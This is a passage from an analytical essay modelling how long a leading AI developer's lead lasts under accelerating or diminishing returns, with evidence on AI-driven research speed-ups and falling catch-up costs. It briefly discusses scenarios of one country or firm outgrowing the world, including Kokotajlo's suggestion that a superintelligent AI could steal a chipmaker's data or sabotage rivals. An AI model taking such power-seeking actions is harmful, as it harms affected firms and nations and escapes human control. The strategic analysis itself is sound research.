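The rival narrows the gap only if m is above 2.8. Under the simple law, with ε = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and a ratio of 10, the threshold would have been 1.26. It would be 4.0 if the whole tenfold lead were in chips, and the same 1.26 if it were all in software.

Most of this protection comes from the leader's chips rather than from acceleration. If λ and β were equal, so that software growth didn't accelerate, the chips would still put the threshold at 2.6. This is because a head start in chips keeps adding to the leader's research every day, while a head start in software only reflects past work.

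Two developers with the same effective compute today can therefore have very different prospects. The example's rival, with m = 1.5, would catch up with a leader whose advantage was all in software, but would keep falling further behind a leader with five times its chips. This holds only while the leader keeps its chip advantage and uses it for research. If the leader uses four-fifths of its chips to serve customers while the rival uses all of its chips for research, they have equal research compute and the leader loses the extra protection. Safety work has the same effect if it takes chips away from research, but not if it mainly needs people and time.

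### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Accelerating growth could in principle turn a modest lead into dominance without any attack. Tom Davidson considers this possibility for national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argues that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output, so growth accelerates as the economy gets bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

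His example gives every country the same equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y is output, Y₀ is today's output and k is a constant. This is the growth law with ε = 1, so an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The American economy is about 8 times the size of the British one, and if both grew at the same steady rate it would stay that way. Under Davidson's equation, it is 15 times as big by the time it has doubled and 71 times as big once it has grown tenfold. Britain would need more than 8 times the American coefficient to catch up.

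If countries trade freely, each one's growth depends on the output of the whole bloc, so the bloc should count as a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A country can be sure of outgrowing the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would bring the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

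Cutting off trade would hurt every country, because none makes everything it needs. No country could make advanced chips alone, for example, without a severe short-term loss of productivity. Davidson considers a case where ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would recover quickly. Such a country might not have to end trade at all, because threatening to do so would let it insist on deals that preserve its advantage.

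Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He finds the spread of technology the strongest objection, and he isn't sure any country would make that effort. He thinks it would most likely come from an American-led bloc tightening its existing controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

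Davidson also discusses whether a single company could do it. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. He estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought it unlikely that machines would copy themselves that quickly, because he expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrived. He later added that this seems more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first.

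The requirement of more than half also applies to AI developers. The example's leader has 91 per cent of the two sides' combined effective compute, which is more than enough if they are the only two developers. If twenty developers of the rival's size shared all their work, they would have twice the leader's effective compute and would outgrow it even if they were just as careful.

Sharing between the leader and the rival would matter even more. If both sides' growth depended on their combined progress, being ahead would no longer make the leader grow faster than the rival, and any m above 1 would let the rival catch up. It would do so when the leader reached 100 times its present effective compute, as under exponential growth, but sooner. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shared improvements can make a whole field's progress self-reinforcing even when no single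 organisation's would be. This would speed up both sides without protecting the leader's lead.

### Whether acceleration has begun

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the most careful test so far. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay the same. This is the condition ε > 0 with those inputs fixed. It holds if the product of three quantities is above 1:

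- how much algorithmic progress each increase in research effort buys, which is the ratio r again
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Cunningham and colleagues put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last from the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Nobody has measured the remaining quantity, so they calculate the minimum required, which is a 15 per cent increase in research effort for each extra point on the index.

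For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at Anthropic's models since February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding assistant. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the system card (safety report) of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff said that the model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4 per cent a point.

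They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but this depends heavily on their estimate of r. They also list a more recent figure for algorithmic progress of 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be 2.1 and the requirement would drop to about 7 per cent a point, which the fourfold gain would meet. But research effort is probably growing faster now than it was then, which would lower r if progress stayed the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months.

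The return may also be rising, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 15 per cent condition requires research effort to double within 4.5 points. Taken at face value, the employees' answers would meet that condition if the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research as a whole speeds up by less than the engineers do because they still have to wait for experiments.

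Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, compared with METR's 1.9.

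These numbers measure how much faster progress has become, not whether it will keep accelerating. A one-off improvement in research tools would raise the coefficient a and leave ε at zero. Judging by public models alone, thezvi finds it arguable that the pace changed only once, at Mythos. If capability caused the whole speed-up, the implied ε depends on how much effective compute grew between the slow period and the fast one. A speed-up of 1.9 implies an ε of 0.28 if compute grew 10-fold and 0.14 if it grew 100-fold. Of these two values, only 0.28 would make the example's tenfold lead permanent. Across both growth assumptions, METR's confidence interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, widens the range of ε to between 0.09 and 0.45.

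Access to the redacted evidence doesn't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very uncertain about it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. He said METR had concluded both that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own and that the pace could nevertheless rise further.

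The best score on the Epoch index has followed a nearly straight line since September 2024, which suggests a lower exponent. If a leader began that period growing 4-fold a year, an ε of 0.3 would have made its growth rate almost six times higher after two years, which would have been unmistakable. An ε of 0.1 would have raised it by only 38 per cent, which is easier to overlook in noisy scores. The public record therefore rules out strong acceleration at the frontier over those two years, but not mild acceleration or a change at one company in the past few months.

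A straight line is also weaker evidence for ε = 0 than it looks. Developers were adding chips and researchers the whole time, and if progress held steady only because of those additions, it would have slowed without them. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent a point also implies that progress would slow with fixed inputs. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, but research effort would have to double to keep progress steady.

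For the leader in the example, whether growth is already accelerating may matter less than when acceleration begins. If both sides grow exponentially for the first two years, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's falls from 10 to 2.5. If strong acceleration (ε = 0.3) begins then, the leader stays ahead only if the rival's growth coefficient is less than 1.3 times its own, and in the example it is 1.5 times. If the same acceleration had begun at once, with the ratio still at 10, the rival would have needed a coefficient twice the leader's to overtake it. A cautious leader can therefore lose the protection of accelerating growth by losing too much of its lead before the acceleration starts.

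The kind of skill that accelerates also matters. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills that improve algorithms from broad ones that affect the rest of the world. They think the narrow skills are more likely to accelerate first, because a computer can check the results automatically. A leader in that position might double its software efficiency every month and still be no better at running a biological defence programme or persuading a government to act. Its measured lead would grow very quickly, but its ability to protect people would keep growing at the old pace.

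## When returns diminish or capability reaches a ceiling

Diminishing returns can mean two things, which affect a lead differently. Effective compute may grow more slowly as its level rises, because each doubling takes more research than the last. This shrinks the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the rival's. Or effective compute may keep growing as fast as before while each doubling improves models' capabilities less. This doesn't affect the ratio, but the same ratio may give the leader a smaller advantage in capability.

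### Growth that slows as the level rises

When growth slows, the acceleration exponent ε is negative, and the solution for accelerating growth still applies. At ε = −0.3, a leader whose current growth rate is 4-fold a year will grow about 3.2-fold in the first year, 2.4-fold in the second and 2-fold in the third.

If the rival is exactly as careful as the leader, both have the same growth coefficient, and the rival repeats the leader's path 14 months behind. But those 14 months contain fewer and fewer doublings, so the ratio lead falls from 10 to 4.3 after one year, 2.9 after two and 2.3 after three, though it never reaches 1. Even against an equally careful rival, then, a leader that needs to be three times as strong loses its usable lead in under two years.

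A rival with 1.5 times the leader's coefficient overtakes the leader sooner than it would under exponential growth. In the table, the leader starts 10 times ahead and is currently growing 4-fold a year.

| ε | Time lag if equally careful | Ratio after three years if equally careful | Catch-up time if m = 1.5 | Leader's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 months | 10 | 3.3 years | 100-fold |
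| −0.1 | 18 months | 4.8 | 3.0 years | 31-fold |
| −0.3 | 14 months | 2.3 | 2.4 years | 10-fold |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 1.7 | 2.0 years | 6-fold |

The catch-up time falls by less than a year between ε = 0 and ε = −0.3, but the leader advances much less in that time. Its capability grows less than 10-fold before the rival catches up, compared with 100-fold under exponential growth. The leader also loses most of its advantage early. After one year, the ratio of its capability to the rival's is 2.2, compared with 5 under exponential growth, and a leader that needs a ratio of at least 5 has less than four months.

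These figures assume a rival that is growing extremely fast today. At ε = −0.3, being small speeds up growth so much that a rival with m = 1.5 would now be growing about 63-fold a year. If it were growing only 8-fold a year, its coefficient would be 0.75 times the leader's, and it would be growing faster than the leader only because it was behind. It would never catch up. The ratio would drop to 5 in about two years and then drift down towards 2.6. To overtake eventually, the rival would have to be growing more than 16-fold a year today.

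When returns diminish, a follower's fast growth is weak evidence that it will overtake the leader, as it was for the East Asian economies. This is somewhat reassuring for a leader that only needs to stay ahead, but not for one that needs to dominate.

ε is negative if research depends on chips rather than on researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so smarter AI researchers add nothing. Software progress then always slows down if the stock of chips is fixed, while if the stock grows, the growth rate of software settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. The paper estimates that this adjustment has a half-life of months. By the same equations, a software lead with no extra chips behind it would fade about as quickly. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge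 that their assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software explosion.

Growth can also slow on a particular date rather than at a particular level, for example because investors stop paying for more chips. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's compute projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, to forecast METR's time horizon. In their model, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

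A slowdown of this sort instead lengthens the leader's head start, provided it affects both sides. Suppose the leader and an equally careful rival both drop from 4-fold growth to 2-fold. The ratio between them stays at 10, but the time lag grows from 20 months to 40. A shortage of money or electricity therefore gives the leader more time to prepare, while a shortage of ideas does not. But if the leader runs out of money first because it operates at a larger scale, the ratio shrinks.

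### When more compute buys less

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the best-known case that a lead in compute will stop mattering. Its "meek" models are those that developers train or run on a small, fixed budget.

Their measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Loss falls as developers use more compute, but it can't fall below a floor, because text is never completely predictable. Gundlach and colleagues use the equation

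loss = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155)

where C is effective training compute. The 1.7 is the floor and the other term is the reducible loss, which falls by 30 per cent whenever compute increases tenfold.

Two developers each start with $1,000 of compute. The poor developer keeps its training spending at $1,000, while the rich one increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the poor developer and 14-fold for the rich one. With these values, the equation gives the following gaps.

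| Years from the start | Rich developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the rich developer's advantage in compute keeps growing. By then both have so little reducible loss left that the difference between them has to be small.

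The date of the peak depends on the starting budget and the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues note that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and that the largest advantage over a developer still on that budget would have come in the early to mid-2020s. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes later, about ten years after the start. The gap changes little if growth in the rich developer's investment slows or stops after five years. *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper for general readers from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, adds that the most expensive models may already have had their biggest advantage.

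In the model, the gap between the developers' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, follows a similar course. It is small at first, then large, then almost zero. The rich developer stays ahead for longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

The real data are much less clear. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (word fragments), and found their scores converged quickly. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, but their training model had put the peak for small models around 2027. They call the parameter data inconclusive.

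Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which large developers are far ahead and can work out safety procedures before similar models become widespread. They suggest that a safe organisation might do well to invest heavily rather than slow down, because it would then have more time to study powerful systems before anyone else had them. This only works if the organisation uses the window for safety research, because spending more later would not reopen it.

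Saturation shrinks the gap in loss between the leader and its rival even if the ratio of their compute stays constant. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, the leader has 10 times the rival's compute, and both grow their compute 4-fold a year. Each side's reducible loss then falls to 4^(−0.15) = 0.81 of its previous value every year, so the gap shrinks by about 19 per cent a year and halves every 3.3 years. After six years, the rival's entire reducible loss is smaller than today's gap, so no amount of compute could restore the leader's current margin.

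*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reaches a similar result for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its fitted curve levels off near a score of 95 per cent, and for the largest models a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 or 2 percentage points, so the leader in the example is barely ahead on this benchmark.

### Small gaps and long tasks

Loss matters only for what it lets a model do, and the gap in ability can grow while the gap in loss shrinks. In the worked case, the gap in loss shrinks by 19 per cent a year, but the rival's reducible loss is always 1.41 times the leader's. If a model's chance of a mistake at each step of a task is proportional to its reducible loss, the leader's models can always handle tasks 1.41 times as long as the rival's. If the leader's models can handle 10-hour tasks today and the rival's can handle 7-hour tasks, the figures ten years later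 are 80 hours and 57, so the gap has grown from 3 hours to 23.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument with the same model of a task as a chain of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it completes half the time is

ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent lets it complete tasks ten times as long, but a test of single steps would barely show the difference.

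Sinha and colleagues also tested this directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own, and all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

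The simple formula doesn't account for the rise in the models' error rate as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's history, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. The task was simple, so the ratio may not hold for real work, but the result is good evidence that models with near-perfect scores on short problems can differ greatly on long ones.

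Gundlach and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They are unsure whether their model applies when AI systems learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) or from data they generate themselves, because such systems no longer just imitate a fixed body of human text. They also accept that small differences might be decisive in a contest where each side looks for situations its opponent can't handle. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the first caveat applies to much of current practice.

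*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, examines which measures of performance converge when two developers' compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. Any measure with an upper limit converges. A measure without one, assuming it behaves regularly, converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. This is because the logarithms of the two developers' compute stay in a fixed ratio, so taking logarithms again gives a fixed difference. Very few measures grow more slowly than log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute is squared. If one developer's compute instead stays ten times the other's, the threshold is log C.

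The same ability can reach a ceiling on one measure and keep growing on another. Fogelson and colleagues used METR's older trend to compare a frontier developer with one on a fixed budget, starting both at GPT-4. With their constants, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around the beginning of 2028 and falls to 8 points by 2033. By then, however, the frontier developer's models can complete tasks more than 200 times as long as the other developer's models can. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

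Whitfill and colleagues tested whether task length keeps rising with compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, task length rose roughly as a power of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of the range. This may be partly because the largest models did not have proportionally more training data, and the fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for that. They estimated most of the task lengths from other benchmarks and don't consider the evidence decisive. Their growth figures imply that task length rises roughly with the square root of effective compute, so a developer with ten times its rival's effective compute would have AI that can do tasks about three times as long, at any level of compute.

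Direct contests also favour the side with more compute. Researchers have found that playing strength in board games such as Hex and Connect Four rises as a power of compute, where a player of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A / (A + B). If strength rose in proportion to compute, a leader that always had 10 times as much compute as its rival would keep winning 91 per cent of their games. But both would soon be able to beat any human. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world chess champion, and someone who only wants to do that gains nothing from a stronger engine.

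How much saturation matters therefore depends on the danger the leader wants to guard against. If the danger is access to instructions, such as the steps for making a pathogen, the leader's extra ability no longer helps once the rival's models can provide them reliably. If the leader has to find and repair weaknesses faster than the rival can exploit them, its relative strength still matters, as Barak assumes. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may draw on different abilities, in which case no single curve would show who is safe.

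### When acceleration stops

Even accelerating growth must eventually reach a limit. Suppose two equally careful developers grow this way and stop at the same maximum level. The ratio lead widens until the leader reaches that level, then shrinks until the rival reaches it too, one time lag later.

A limit on capability can also let a rival catch up when it otherwise never would. At ε = 0.3, the example's rival never catches up under the plain growth law. But if growth stops at 1,000 times the leader's present level, the leader reaches that limit after 2.1 years and the rival reaches it eleven months later. The leader's ratio lead grows from 10 to about 280 by the time it reaches the limit. It stays at least five times ahead for the first nine of the eleven months, then loses its overwhelming superiority. The ratio alone is a poor guide to how safe the lead is, because it peaks less than a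 year before the rival catches up.

The remaining lead depends on where the limit lies. If software has a ceiling but chips don't, both sides end up with equally good software, and the ratio lead falls to their ratio of chips. A leader with 5 times the rival's chips and twice its software level would keep a lead of 5, while a leader whose whole advantage was in software would keep no lead.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed about what happens after explosive software progress ends, in the discussion under Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the rest. They agreed that a six-month lead could be enormous while software was improving explosively. Davidson estimated that it would mean about a millionfold difference in effective compute, comparable to having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times as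 fast and are much smarter. But he argued that once this rapid improvement ended, a country such as Germany would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and could recover if industrial growth still had years to run.

Kokotajlo granted this, but he expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. By the time the laggard had almost equally good AI, the leader would own more than half of the world's productive capacity, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, and could stop trading. He also argued that if progress were 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would amount to a 50-year lead in military technology.

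The economic part of this disagreement depends on how quickly a country can double its productive capital. A country with a quarter of the world's capital has to triple it to match everyone else combined, assuming theirs stays the same. To do that in six months, it must double its capital in less than four months. A country with 5 per cent must grow 19-fold, which means doubling every six weeks. If doubling takes a year, as Davidson first assumed for the period soon after AGI, six months would raise a country's share only from 25 to 32 per cent, and the laggards would recover. Davidson agreed that a country which passed half of the world's capital in time could outgrow the rest of the world, but thought it was hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months that soon.

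Davidson also said that existing companies could hold out for generous terms from the leader. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, could wait six months and deal with the laggard instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that this would be fast enough, since much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads and its factories contain years of its suppliers' output. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might use sabotage to stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years, which would leave ASML with no laggard to wait for.

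How long a lead lasts also depends on compute. Kokotajlo first imagined Israel six months ahead of the United States with 5 per cent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He then withdrew the example because the United States would catch up quickly.

Neither of them had data on how fast a robot economy could double, because none exists. Kokotajlo also assumes that the leader spends its six months building as fast as it can. A cautious leader that spent the first three months on safety tests would have to fit the same growth into the remaining three. If it started with a quarter of the world's capital, it would need a doubling time of under two months instead of four.

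## The falling cost of reaching a fixed capability

A rival that wants to do one dangerous thing only has to match a capability the leader already has, and the cost of doing so keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a program to label 93 per cent of the photographs in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

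### How long until the rival can afford it

Suppose the leader pays a certain amount to reach some level, and the cost of reaching that level then falls by a factor F each year. On the day the leader gets there, the rival's budget is too small, but it grows by a factor G each year. After t years the level costs 1/F^t of what the leader paid, and the rival has G^t times its original budget. The rival can afford the level when

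(F × G)^t = leader's original cost / rival's budget

Taking logarithms gives

delay = ln(leader's original cost / rival's budget) / ln(F × G)

If the rival's budget never grows, G is 1 and only F matters. The table gives the delay in years for that case.

| Leader's original cost divided by rival's budget | F = 3 | F = 6 | F = 16 | F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
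| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

In the running example, the rival's 8-fold growth could come from costs falling 6-fold and its budget rising by a third each year. The formula then gives the same 1.1 years as before. For the rest of the 3.3 years that the leader stays ahead, the rival can do everything the leader can do today.

Raising F twentyfold, from 3 to 60, shortens the delay by a factor of only 3.7. Raising money helps the rival most when costs fall slowly. If the rival doubles its budget every year, the delay for a tenfold gap drops from 2.1 years to 1.3 at F = 3, but only from about seven months to six at F = 60.

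The values of F in the table are estimates of how quickly the required computation falls, but chips also get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run gain in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, so a 6-fold annual fall in computation is a 9-fold annual fall in cost. At that rate, a tenfold gap lasts just over a year.

Each new level of capability also costs the leader more than the last. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls 9-fold a year, a rival whose budget stays at a tenth of what the leader spends today could afford today's frontier after a year. But it could not afford the level the leader reaches two years from now until 2.2 years after the leader gets there. If the rival instead started at a tenth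 of the leader's spending and raised it as fast as the leader does, it would stay eight months behind.

### Estimates of the decline

Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models the usual figure is 3-fold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

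Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then described each model with the equation

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where k is what extra compute buys and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. At the frontier b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50.

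The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, got a higher estimate with a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher found the models that had set a new record for reaching that score with the least training compute, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by how much the researcher trusted each line.

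Some of these lines are clearly unreliable. One falls 30,000-fold a year, partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores with far less about a week later, too soon for anyone to have invented a tenfold improvement in between. But when the researcher removed Grok 3 and another very large model, the average was still 44-fold a year and the median 16-fold. The researcher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

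A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the full version of MIRI's post, gives a similar result. A smaller Qwen3 model came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher and took about a tenth as much compute to train. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about 40-fold a year, though two models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rate.

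In the discussion under the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped write *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued that the method was unreliable because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. But he agreed that 3-fold was too low. He forecast that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, not far from the MIRI researcher's 20-fold. He expected even this to overstate the real rate.

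### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Frontier efficiency is how much software advances improve the best models for a given amount of compute, and it matters for the leader's growth. F measures catch-up efficiency, which is how much cheaper it becomes to reach a capability that a developer has already reached.

Catching up is often easier than reaching a capability first, because the follower knows it is possible and can train on the outputs of existing models, a technique known as distillation. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, while the MIRI researcher included them. Including them seems right for estimating how long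 the rival takes to catch up, as long as it has access to the outputs of a strong enough model.

Frontier efficiency is harder to measure because it requires guessing how much compute older methods would have needed to do something that nobody had yet done. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the amount was sometimes astronomical, so their 44-fold figure may greatly understate how much image recognition had improved.

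The choice of models matters too, even with a single set of data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models and give three figures for a period of about two years:

- Methods shared across the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3-fold a year.
- The least compute with which any major developer reached a modest score fell 50-fold, or about 7-fold a year.
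- With small developers included, that minimum fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year.

The typical developer's costs therefore fell far more slowly than the best developers' costs. A rival's skill can matter as much as its budget. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of small models used compute 61 times as efficiently as others. At F = 6, general progress would take 2.3 years to close that gap.

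The 8,000-fold figure probably does not apply to advanced capabilities. It is for a score of only 15 per cent, adjusted for lucky guesses, which a small model can reach with well-chosen data. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute.

Ho's best guess, counting all the training that follows pre-training, is that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy, and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that one of Ho's earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good software. On Ho's numbers, a rival with a tenth of the leader's original budget could reach the same capability in about a year, with a plausible range of seven months to 3.3 years. Even at the slow end of that range, a tenfold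 gap in spending would not keep a capability exclusive for a decade.

### Savings that grow with scale

A small rival may not get the savings that these estimates imply. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the total compute saving between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that figure by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Those improvements explained less than 10-fold, and adding others from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

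They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the improvements they examined reduce the compute needed 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of that reduction comes from savings that grow with scale. For very small models, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips.

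Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. This is true of what each can build with its own budget, so new algorithms widen the leader's relative lead. But the saving on a fixed capability depends on how advanced the capability is, not on who trains the model. A small developer that builds a GPT-4-class model with a transformer instead of an LSTM saves as much as a large one would, even if it could never have afforded the LSTM version. If dangerous capabilities need large models, an invention like the transformer lowers their cost by more than it lowers the cost of easier ones.

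But the finding does suggest that F could be lower than the historical trend. The switch to the transformer happened only once, but larger models have since looked more efficient relative to LSTMs simply because they are larger. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of models can appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. This kind of progress does not help a rival match a transformer. If there were no other kind, the rival would benefit only from cheaper chips, and with those improving 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap would last 5.7 years.

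The data from 2023 to 2025 count against such a low figure. Transformers were already standard by then, yet the compute needed to reach a fixed score still fell quickly. The experiments also don't cover the recent use of reinforcement learning, and Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. He also notes that models improved over the past year with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

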